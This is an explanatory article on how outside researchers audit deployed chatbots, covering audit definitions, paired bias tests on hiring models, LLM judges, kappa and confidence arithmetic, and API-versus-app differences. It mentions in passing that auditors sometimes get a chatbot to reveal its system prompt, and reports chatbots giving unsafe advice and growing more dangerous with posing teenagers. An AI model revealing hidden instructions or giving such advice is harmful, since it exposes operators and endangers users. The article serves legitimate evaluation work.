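# Third-party audits of deployed language models: how outside researchers find safety problems in specific applications

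## What is a third-party audit of a deployed language model?

A third-party audit of a deployed language model is a structured test of an AI product against a stated standard, carried out by people who neither built nor bought it. Typically, researchers write questions like those real users ask, put them to a chatbot, and compare the answers with what experts consider correct. They might check whether a health assistant sends people with dangerous symptoms to hospital, or whether a legal assistant cites cases that exist.

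A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece from the text so far. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers using a vast body of writing until the predictions become good, then train it further to answer requests. Almost any office task can take the form of text, so the model is "general-purpose": it can summarise a contract, translate a letter or comment on a rash without a separate program for each. Each particular use, such as deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is an *application*, and the developer cannot foresee or test all of them.

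### One model, many products

Almost everyone who uses a language model does so through a *deployed system*, which combines the model with instructions, filters, search, memory and an interface. A recital to the EU's AI Act makes the same distinction, treating a model as an AI system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

A bank building a chatbot might write a *system prompt*, hidden instructions that the software places before each customer's message, to restrict the conversation to the bank's own accounts. *Retrieval* software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so the answer can use this month's fees. Filters scan incoming and outgoing messages and block some. A memory function stores details from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. Customers use the chatbot through a *chat interface*, which is a website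 or app. Programmers can also send prompts straight to the model through an *API* (application programming interface), which bypasses most of the consumer product, so the answers may differ.

Several firms usually share the work of building and running an application based on a language model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's machines, while a client developer adds the safety filters and specialist knowledge. Researchers call this arrangement an algorithmic supply chain. Each party can generally see and control only its own part. If a bank deploys a chatbot, for example, the model's developer may never see the bank's system prompt, and the bank cannot inspect the model's training. An outside researcher usually sees neither and works with what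 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading the answers without seeing how the system produces them.

### Who counts as a third party

Specialists do not agree on what "audit" or "third party" means. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, the founder of a governance lab counted two or three definitions of "audit" in use at a single event.

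Audits are conventionally classified by who conducts them. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current international standard, a first-party audit is an organisation's audit of itself, and a second-party audit is one that a customer or other interested outsider conducts on a supplier. Third-party audits are those for certification, accreditation or legal compliance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies this convention to AI, defining the third party as an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit, usually under standards fixed beforehand. By that definition, the work of journalists, academics and non-profits does not count as auditing, although Raji and colleagues credit it with some of the most striking findings of algorithmic harm.

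*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, defines third parties as people with no contractual relationship to the audited company, and counts contractors the company hires as second parties. This definition and the one used by Raji and colleagues can classify the same audit differently. In 2018, Facebook hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit, but it counts as a second-party audit under the survey's definition.

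The label "third-party audit" matters because it suggests independence. The recruitment company pymetrics marketed a peer-reviewed study of its screening software as a third-party audit, although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many members of the research community that had published the study protested in an open letter.

The contract test fits chatbots better because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. They reserve the term "frontier AI audit" for work that verifies a leading developer's safety claims and evaluates its practices with deep access to non-public information, and they call anything less an assessment. They argue that outsiders cannot see the conditions under which a company ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. This is a strong objection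 to judging a company from outside, but a weaker one to testing whether a product gives patients bad advice, because anyone can read the advice.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* lists several kinds of third-party auditor, including investigative newsrooms such as ProPublica and the Markup, civil-society groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union, law firms, public bodies and independent academics. In the paper's best-known example, ProPublica analysed a score meant to predict reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The field was small at the time of the paper's survey. Of 152 respondents, 56 had ever taken part in an AI audit, and 11 described themselves as third-party auditors. Since chatbots became consumer products, broadcasters have tested how they report the news, and consumer associations have asked them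 everyday money and legal questions. Commercial firms also run tests, and some sell certification to the companies they examine.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and testing before release

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items, usually with automatic scoring and no human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats benchmarking as one narrow branch of evaluation, though many people in industry use "benchmark" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Benchmarks let researchers compare models on a common scale. An auditor may also use a fixed set of questions, but to check whether a particular product meets a particular duty, which requires a standard from outside the test, such as a clinical guideline.

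In *red teaming*, human or automated testers try to provoke harmful output and change their approach as they learn what works. A successful attack proves that a failure can happen, but not how often ordinary users would run into it, because the attackers' prompts are not representative of ordinary prompts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds conventional benchmarks weak on the human and social side of real deployment, and urges red teams to go beyond automated tests of single exchanges and test the sustained conversations that people actually have.

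Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems these testers found. Testing before release can keep a fault from reaching the public, but the testers depend on the developer for access, and most of the products that other firms will build on the model do not exist yet. An auditor of a deployed system needs no invitation and can examine the product people use. However, companies constantly change models, instructions and filters, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

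### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The method comes from the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. A landlord who turns away one Black applicant can always give a reason other than race. But if many landlords each hear from applicants who match in everything but race, and the Black applicants do systematically worse, those other reasons no longer explain the result.

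Later researchers did the same by mail, sending employers equivalent résumés under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and comparing the replies. Written applications isolate the cause better than human testers do, because two people always differ in more than one respect and may unconsciously bring about the result they expect. Researchers can likewise write two chatbot prompts that are identical except for one attribute, which makes a *paired test*.

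Course slides from Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, date the auditing of AI from about 2010. They cite Latanya Sweeney's finding of 2013 that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white ones. A year later Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed a programme of such work on online platforms and described five designs:

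- *Code audit*: researchers obtain the platform's algorithm and examine it directly.
- *Noninvasive user audit*: researchers ask users what the platform showed them, or collect their records with permission.
- *Scraping audit*: a script sends the platform repeated queries and researchers analyse what comes back.
- *Sock puppet audit*: programs pose as users, through invented accounts whose traits the researchers vary.
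- *Crowdsourced or collaborative audit*: human testers, paid or volunteer, play the part that programs play in a sock puppet audit.

Sandvig and colleagues preferred human testers, partly because American law on computer misuse made automated ones risky. They expected little from reading code, because expert programmers had publicly disagreed about what the published part of Reddit's ranking algorithm did, and because some harmful behaviour may appear only when an algorithm runs on particular data. Language models are even harder to audit by reading, since their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. Most chatbot audits therefore derive from the scraping and sock puppet designs, in which a script sends the questions, often in the voice of an invented user. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues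 applied the sock puppet design to the original subject of audits, housing discrimination, by building artificial online profiles associated with specific demographic groups.

Housing auditors estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, without focusing on any one of them. A platform audit targets one company, which makes it closer to investigative reporting, and Sandvig and colleagues expected organised corporate opposition. They also insisted on running many trials. A single strange YouTube recommendation, like a single bad chatbot answer, can have any number of causes, and only a pattern across many trials is evidence about the system.

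### Three layers of audit

It can be unclear what an audit of a language model should examine. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers. A *governance audit* examines the procedures, lines of responsibility and quality control of the company that provides the model, which requires documents and staff interviews. A *model audit* examines the trained model before release, including how well it performs, how it handles unexpected input, whether it leaks its training data and how often it produces falsehoods. An *application audit* examines a product built on the model. Auditors check that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the provider intended, and they track its effects on people over time.

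The scheme assumes that risk is hard to judge apart from the context of use. Earlier technical audits dealt with systems that had one function in a well-defined setting, such as software for analysing radiology images, so the auditor knew what an error was. Now one company trains a language model and many others adapt it for purposes the first never considered. An auditor examining the model alone can find skewed training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and jurisdiction in which the model is used. Truthfulness is also hard to judge without a specific use in mind. The benchmark TruthfulQA has 817 questions across 38 domains, but Mökander and colleagues caution that even a strong score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

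They wanted all three kinds of audit, with independent auditors and providers working together. People who test a public chatbot without the company's help mostly reach only the application layer. Brundage and colleagues would focus on the underlying model, because an improvement there reaches every product built on it. They accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments, but argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems right when an audit finds no problems, since a few hundred good answers are little evidence about faults the questions didn't test for. But the condition seems unnecessary when an audit does find a problem. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, that finding is valid whatever anyone knows about the underlying model.

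### The layers in between

In *Caught in the Cascade* (2025), Neumann and Singh argue that model audits and application audits, even together, leave a gap, because model auditors test general abilities under controlled conditions while application auditors look only at final outputs. The gap includes the system prompt, the memory, the retrieved documents and the filters, each of which can alter what the next one receives. Researchers mostly study these parts one at a time. Some parts also take precedence over others. Under OpenAI's "chain of command", the platform's rules override the developer's instructions, which override the user's preferences, so a safeguard that works in isolation may fail when a higher-ranking instruction conflicts with it.

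Neumann and Singh give the example of a hypothetical mental health chatbot. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and the memory function retrieves recent messages about project deadlines and late nights at work. Those messages trigger a workplace counselling protocol, and a safety filter combines the signals and escalates the case as potential burnout. In the 2026 version, where an employer runs the chatbot, the escalation ends with a formal report on file. Without the stored messages, the chatbot might have replied to the same remark with a few sympathetic sentences. A model audit would show that the model recognises distress, and an application audit would record the intervention, but neither would trace the escalation to the memory function. Neumann and Singh add that the escalation may even be desirable.

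Both papers make arguments but don't measure how often such chains do harm. They also concede that an application audit may register the effect and miss only the cause. The effect is what matters to a patient, but whoever decides which company must repair the fault needs to know the cause. The argument poses the greatest problem for outside testing when components operate only under certain conditions. A new test account, for example, has no stored messages, so the memory function contributes nothing, and the auditor examines a product that long-standing users no longer have.

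*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) makes a related argument about personal cues. ("Third-person" here refers to tests in which a model judges somebody else, as in résumé screening, not to third-party audits.) In the paper's example, two people make the same request for help with a salary negotiation. One gets assertive tactics and the other gets hedged suggestions, because a name or profile has influenced the answer. A test that sends every question from one anonymous account cannot detect this difference.

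Neumann and Singh call for methods that trace data through each point where components meet, and for tests that vary the configuration. Most of that requires the companies' cooperation, but an outsider can still vary whatever an ordinary user can. For example, an outsider can switch the memory on and off, build up a history before asking the question, or change the name on the account, and check whether the answer changes.

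## How does an outside researcher design and run an audit?

Outside audits follow much the same stages for any product. The researcher decides which harm to look for and who would suffer it, collects questions those people might ask, chooses how to access the product, and asks it each question, often several times. Experts or software then score the answers. The researcher estimates how much chance could have affected the score, tells the developer what went wrong, and publishes the results. Mistakes in the early stages are the hardest to fix, because careful scoring can't make up for questions that real users would never ask.

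### Finding the questions

Whether a chatbot is "safe" is too vague a question to test, so Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, narrowed it to users whose partners spy on them or harass them through phones, shared accounts or trackers, and who ask a chatbot for technical help. Advice that would suit almost anyone else can endanger them. If a woman changes all her passwords while her husband is monitoring her phone, he may notice and the abuse may get worse. The standard on the team's website, NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, is "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?"

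The researchers wanted questions in survivors' own words where possible. They took 431 from published studies of this kind of abuse, some quoted from interviews and others rewritten from a researcher's description of a case. They used those questions as search terms to find another 340 on Reddit and 412 on Quora. From these 1,183 questions, they kept 385 that involved an intimate partner, abuse through technology and a request for technical help. They labelled each by type of abuse, such as tracking or impersonation, and by means, such as spyware or a shared phone plan, then selected at most four questions for each combination. This left 193 questions, including 54 that an abuser might have written. The team analysed those 54 separately.

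Drawing questions this way covers rare kinds of abuse that a random sample of the same size would probably miss, but the sample no longer reflects how often survivors ask about each kind.

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) recommend gathering test questions from actual users. If an auditor can't do that, they suggest using the sample questions that companies publish to show customers what a chatbot can do. They warn against reusing text that people wrote for some other purpose. Earlier tests for dialect bias, for example, had used a set of tweets in African American English, each paired with a crowdworker's "translation" into standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that in over 10% of pairs, the original contained more common swear words than the translation. If a model responds worse to the originals,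 it may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

### Changing one thing at a time

The tweets failed as a paired test because the tweets in each pair differed in more than one way. Résumés are easier to control because a researcher can change only the name.

The first well-known tests of this kind on language models date from 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) describes how Bloomberg reporters put names associated with different groups on equally qualified résumés and had GPT-3.5 rank them 1,000 times. The direction of the bias depended on the job. According to the project's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, GPT-3.5 ranked distinctively Black names first least often for a financial analyst job and favored women's names for a human resources role. The University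 of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes a test in which researchers varied the names on over 550 résumés, and three open models favored the white-associated names 85% of the time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They gave each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview. This produced 24,024 pairs per model.

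In most pairs, both candidates get the same answer, so the evidence of bias comes from the discordant pairs, where one gets a "yes" and the other a "no". GPT-3.5 favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, gives white names an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the discordant pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how unlikely the actual split would be in that case, and 953 to 443 is far more uneven than chance would produce.

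No later model significantly favoured white names. Several showed no detectable gap, and others favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. For gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men and most of the later models favoured women.

A model's decisions can depend on names even when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the white name in 871 pairs and the Black name in 904, which almost cancel out in the average. But in those 1,775 pairs, 7% of the total, candidates who differed only in name received different decisions. Some of these differences may be noise, because identical requests can produce different outputs even with the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, set to zero. Gao and colleagues used that setting and treated the model's answers as fixed. Sending each résumé twice with the same name would show how much of the 7% comes from the name.

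The number of pairs also matters, because a small paired test that finds no bias rules out only large biases. For GPT-3.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, a margin of about 0.3 either way. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 500 pairs the margin would have been about seven times wider, or 2.1 points, which is as large as the gap being measured.

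Gao and colleagues tested models through programming interfaces with their own prompt, so an employer's screening software may behave differently. GPT-3.5 output "yes" for 91% of candidates, compared with a callback rate of around 6.5% in the classic field experiment that used the names "Emily" and "Lakisha".

The result also depends on what the researcher asks the model to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five older models estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average, by 1% to 3%. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, which invited women to interview slightly more often than men in one study but estimated in the other that men would earn $899 more. The studies also used different cues. Keita and colleagues changed pronouns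 and descriptive words along with names, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When they separated the effects, the descriptive words accounted for a large part of the salary gap.

A paired test shows how one cue affected one decision under one prompt, so it can't support a conclusion as broad as "this model is biased against women". Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test with 14.8 million prompts, in which both the size and the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue used to signal a group. Averages can also hide how models treat particular combinations of attributes. A 2025 experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, which its researchers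 describe in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, found that leading models favoured women but marked down Black men. Researchers can look for such effects with a factorial design, which varies several attributes together.

### The real product or a copy

Cost partly determines whether researchers type questions into the product or send them by script. Prakash and colleagues queried GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 by script. They entered all 193 questions by hand into both Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots built for abuse survivors, because these are available only through websites.

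Harvey and colleagues tried a third option, building a copy of the product. The auditor obtains the product's system prompt, sometimes by getting the chatbot to reveal it, and gives it to a publicly available model that a script can query. They advise against relying on a copy unless the auditor knows both the underlying model and the system prompt. If the product has extra safeguards that the auditor can't reproduce, the auditor can't use the copy to test whatever those safeguards control. Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, for example, uses a calculator, so a copy without one would make arithmetic mistakes that pupils never see. Auditors should also ask the real product some of the same questions and check that the answers match.

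One group of researchers audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They started with questions that Amazon had published and rewrote them in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, using a rule-based program built on linguists' descriptions of dialects. They then made less formal versions, in lower case, without punctuation and finally with typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's phone app from a new account, clearing the history each time.

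Most of the problems that Harvey and colleagues could explain came from leaving out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. Rufus answered 6 of 108 product questions wrongly when they contained the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", and 25 of 36 wrongly when they didn't. Asked "This jacket machine washable?", it searched for other jackets. Harvey and colleagues claim only to have found a bias against certain text, because a program wrote the dialect versions and real speakers may write to a shopping assistant differently.

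For the copy, they gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt found online and sent it 1,620 prompts. They could not confirm that the system prompt came from Rufus, and they knew that Amazon used its own model, so Rufus was a poor candidate by their own criteria. The copy also had no access to Amazon's catalogue, so it lacked the information to say whether a jacket was washable. They could compare only how often each system was "unsure", meaning it asked for clarification or said it lacked information. On that measure, the copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90% of the time. This agreement is encouraging for a cheap method, but the measure leaves out wrong answers, which were the more serious finding.

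### Longer conversations and repeated runs

People often keep talking after the first answer, so researchers test longer conversations too. They give a second language model a character and a situation and have it write the user's messages. A script passes messages between that model and the product, and the auditors score the whole transcript. Human testers can also play the user. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes an investigation in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers. The chatbots' answers often became more dangerous as the conversation went on, which a test of single questions would have missed.

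The simulated user is the weak point of the method, because a model playing a teenager may explain itself more clearly than a teenager would, or mention its distress sooner, which makes the chatbot's task easier. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental health conversations with adolescents, and in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). They can spot an implausible character, but their ratings don't show that real users would have written the same messages. Conversations also vary between runs, because a slightly different first reply leads to a different second message. One run of a ten-turn conversation is therefore only one of many that could have happened.

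A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks its words partly at random. Programmers can often reduce this randomness, but people using an app generally can't. Auditors therefore ask each question several times, and the more the answers vary, the more repetitions they need. Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus gave the same reply each time it got the same prompt, so they asked each question once.

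### Scoring the answers

Some tests have a *gold label*, an answer that experts have agreed in advance is correct, so scoring is mostly a matter of comparing the model's answer with it. Advice to a frightened person has no single correct wording, so Prakash and colleagues wrote a rubric and had two raters apply it. For each answer, the raters first agreed on trustworthy sources, about three on average, such as guidance from organisations that support survivors. They then rated the answer's accuracy and completeness on three-point scales and marked it safe or unsafe.

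The team rated 268 answers, 139 from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the other three chatbots, to questions that did not seem to come from abusers. They found 86% lacking in accuracy, completeness or safety. The share rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, even though Aimee was designed for abuse survivors and the researchers' prompts to GPT-4o and Claude had asked for advice that put safety first. In 21 cases a chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, for problems it does not stop, such as spyware or harassment. The most common safety fault, found in 88 cases, was failing to warn against tipping off the abuser.

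An answer could fall short by leaving out one useful step, so the 86% figure doesn't measure how many answers would hurt someone. How strictly to define an error is a separate choice. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are also old models by now, and the study's lasting contribution is its method, which includes a check on whether users could have spotted the faults themselves. The researchers showed answers to 114 survivors and asked how confident they would feel following the advice and how hard it would be to follow. The survivors rated the answers that experts considered perfect no differently from the flawed ones. The comparison included only 22 perfect answers, so it could have missed a modest difference.

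Expert scores are only useful if another expert would give roughly the same ones. The obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which two raters agree, but raters who mostly say "safe" will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two raters each judge 100 answers. Both call 60 safe and both call 20 unsafe, and they disagree on the other 20, with each rater calling 10 of those unsafe. They agree on 80%. Each rater says "safe" 70% of the time and "unsafe" 30% of the time, so if they were guessing at those rates, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of answers. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

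(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Prakash and colleagues report kappas of 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety on 30 answers that both raters scored, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. They also report 100% agreement on accuracy, but both raters considered all 30 answers completely accurate, so this doesn't show whether they would agree about an inaccurate one. In the full set, the raters found inaccuracies in 44% of GPT-4o's answers and 62% of Ruth's. Each rater reviewed the other's scores, which gives some protection against inconsistent scoring.

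The comparison between Rufus and its copy needs the same correction for chance agreement. Two unrelated chatbots that were each unsure 5% of the time would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of prompts. Agreement above 90% is therefore good evidence that the copy is faithful only if unsure answers were fairly common.

### Language models as judges

Having experts review thousands of transcripts is expensive, so many researchers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that receives an answer and a scoring rule and returns a verdict. The SAFE-Teen researchers found that judging one criterion at a time gave clearer majority decisions and made the verdicts easier to compare with clinicians' comments.

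Agreement between LLM judges and human experts varies widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement between 66% and 96% across 13 studies. The figure can also depend on which expert opinion the judge is compared with. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

A judge's errors can bias the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge by its *sensitivity*, the share of good answers it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad answers it fails. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If 50 of 100 answers are good, it passes 45 of them and 15 of the bad ones, for a score of 60%. If 95 are good, it passes about 87 in all, so the score is too low. This judge's scores are too high for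 any product that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any that is right more often, so they understate the difference between a weak product and a strong one.

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, simple arithmetic reverses the distortion:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first example this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, the correct figure. The auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that humans have also scored. For the same judge and a reported score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that an auditor would need about 200 human-scored answers for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide, however many answers the judge had scored.

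Checking the judge is harder in a safety audit when unsafe answers are rare. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten unsafe ones, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes this problem in a study where three physicians checked the judge. The first two review sets, of 120 and 90 answers, contained too few that the physicians considered unsafe, so the researchers added 72 answers from the test conditions most likely to produce unsafe ones. They chose these without looking at the judge's verdicts. If they had chosen only answers the judge had already flagged, it would have seemed to catch every unsafe answer.

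*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether four chatbots would notice missing information or answer confidently anyway. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, then compared how four AI judges and doctors rated the chatbots' answers. On a sample of 50 answers, the judges each passed between 66% and 84%. One independent clinician passed 52%, and Afrasyab concludes that the judges are too lenient. But the other independent clinician passed 70%, which is within the judges' range. The judges also tended to favour models from their own makers, and a different chatbot looked safest when Afrasyab excluded the judge from the same company. Afrasyab works for a company and was himself a third rater, but his ratings are not included in the two clinician figures.

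Disagreement among experts limits what any judge can achieve. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, individual clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on a chance-corrected scale, and the main judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. A consensus is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks, so the higher figure does not show that the judge is better than a clinician. In SAFE-Teen, agreement among the three clinicians was only 0.55, partly because they differed over when a rule applied at all. A judge can also do badly on one criterion despite a good overall figure. For replies to users showing signs of psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports overall kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for three judges, but between 0.34 and 1.00 on individual criteria. An auditor who uses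 a judge should therefore check it against experts on the audit's own material, one criterion at a time, even if it did well in another study.

### How far off could the number be?

If an auditor asks 300 questions and finds no dangerous answer, the test still cannot confidently exclude a failure rate of 1%. If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a rate of 1%, 300 safe answers in a row would happen about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range is about 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to one failure in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

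Repeated answers to the same question are usually not independent, because a chatbot that handles a question well once will probably do so again. Statisticians describe this with a correlation *r* between answers to the same question, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always alike. With *m* answers per question, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If an auditor asks 10 questions 16 times each and *r* is 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, so the 160 answers are worth about 12 independent ones.

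If none of the 160 answers is dangerous, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 22%, based on 12 effective answers. The 3/*n* shortcut gives 25% because it is less accurate for small samples. Dividing 3 by 160 would wrongly put the limit below 2%, because it counts every repeat as an independent answer. To lower the limit, the auditor needs more questions. More repeats would barely help, since even endless repeats could not raise the effective sample above 10/0.8, or 12.5. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much the product's answers to one question vary.

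Good studies allow for this when they estimate uncertainty. Gao and colleagues used each job advertisement four times, so they resampled whole advertisements and kept the pairs from each together. Afrasyab's 50 rated answers came from only 33 prompts, so he resampled the prompts. The Rufus figure of 25 errors in 36 needs similar care because Harvey and colleagues produced their prompts by rewriting a smaller set of questions at several levels of formality. The contrast with 6 in 108 is so large that the pattern is probably real, but the 69% error rate is a rough estimate.

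### From test cases to real users

Like red teamers, auditors deliberately choose hard cases, so none of these calculations gives the failure rate among ordinary users. Suppose a chatbot fails on 60% of hard cases and 1% of ordinary ones. If hard cases make up 1% of real conversations, it fails in about 1.6% of conversations overall. If they make up 10%, it fails in 6.9%. The audit provides the 60% figure, but calculating the overall rate also requires finding out how common hard cases are.

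In the study of abuse survivors, most of the questions from forums are real, but the researchers spread their sample across every combination of abuse and technology they had found. A rare method of tracking could therefore count for as much as a common worry about passwords. The 86% describes that sample, and a reader could easily mistake it for the rate among the questions survivors ordinarily ask chatbots, which might be higher or lower.

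A random sample of real conversations would supply the missing proportions. It would also show how people write, including the details they leave out and the follow-up questions they ask when an answer confuses them. But the companies hold these records, so outsiders mostly depend on conversations that users have published or donated. These users may differ from others, and people are probably least willing to share the conversations that matter most to a safety audit.

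A random sample of real conversations will contain few rare events. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a medical emergency, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one. Random sampling works best alongside purpose-written cases, so that researchers can use real conversations to estimate how often a situation arises and written cases to test how the product handles it.

### Telling the developer and publishing

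An auditor who finds a serious fault usually sends the developer the exact prompts, answers, dates and account type before publishing, so that the developer's engineers can reproduce the problem. The auditor should save the evidence first, because a fix may make the original result impossible to reproduce. If the details could help someone cause harm, the auditor can withhold them or delay publication.

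A published audit needs enough detail for others to check it. Gao and colleagues print their full prompt and the number of discordant pairs for every model, so readers can see that GPT-5.4-mini had 1,775 differing decisions despite its near-zero gap. Prakash and colleagues released their questions and the chatbots' answers, along with the experts' ratings and reasons. Afrasyab states which analyses he planned before seeing the data and which he added later. This matters because a researcher who tries enough analyses will find something striking by chance. For audits that use an LLM judge, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether the scores are raw or corrected, how the researchers checked the judge, and which sources of random variation the confidence interval covers.

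If an auditor publishes every test question, the developer can fix those particular answers, or a later model may learn them from its training data. A repeat of the test will then show an improvement that users with slightly different questions don't get. An auditor who plans to test the product again can keep some questions unpublished and compare the results on both sets.

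## Do tests through the API show what users get?

Tests through the API show only roughly what users get. Most audits send their questions through an API, while most people use a website or app. In 2026 several research teams compared answers to the same questions from both. The differences were usually small on exam-style questions, but some were very large on behaviour that matters for safety, such as siding with whoever is asking. The direction of the differences also varied between models, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction to an API result.

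### Why researchers use the API

A script can send thousands of prompts to an API in a day, keep the settings fixed and save every answer. Chat interfaces are much slower to test. One team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies' websites or setting off their bot detection. At that pace, one account would need about 24 days to ask all 28,659 questions in the six standard benchmarks the team started from. The team used a condensed set of 858 questions instead.

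Through an API, a researcher can also choose a dated version of the model, write the system prompt and set the temperature. Removing most of the product in this way helps researchers study the model itself, but an audit of the product then misses the intermediate layers that Neumann and Singh describe. In the product, the company may also switch models during a conversation. OpenAI has said that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a reasoning model, and nothing indicates that it does the same for API users.

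*Context validity* is whether a result measured in one setting holds in the setting where people use the system. Realistic questions and careful scoring don't guarantee it. Doctors might grade answers to real patients' questions, but if the answers came from a product that patients don't use, the grades may not apply to the one they do. The right test setting depends on the claim. A hospital that builds its own app on an API learns more from API tests with its own system prompt than from tests of ChatGPT's website.

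### Seven systems and nine benchmarks

The most thorough comparison is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), by Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two settings of Gemini on questions from nine benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks cover science, arithmetic, general knowledge and common sense. The other three test social bias, factual recall and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

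They asked each question five times by each route between March and May 2026, using new accounts with memory turned off. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, where they could only tell the model not to use it. A script waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so an update between the tests is unlikely to explain the results.

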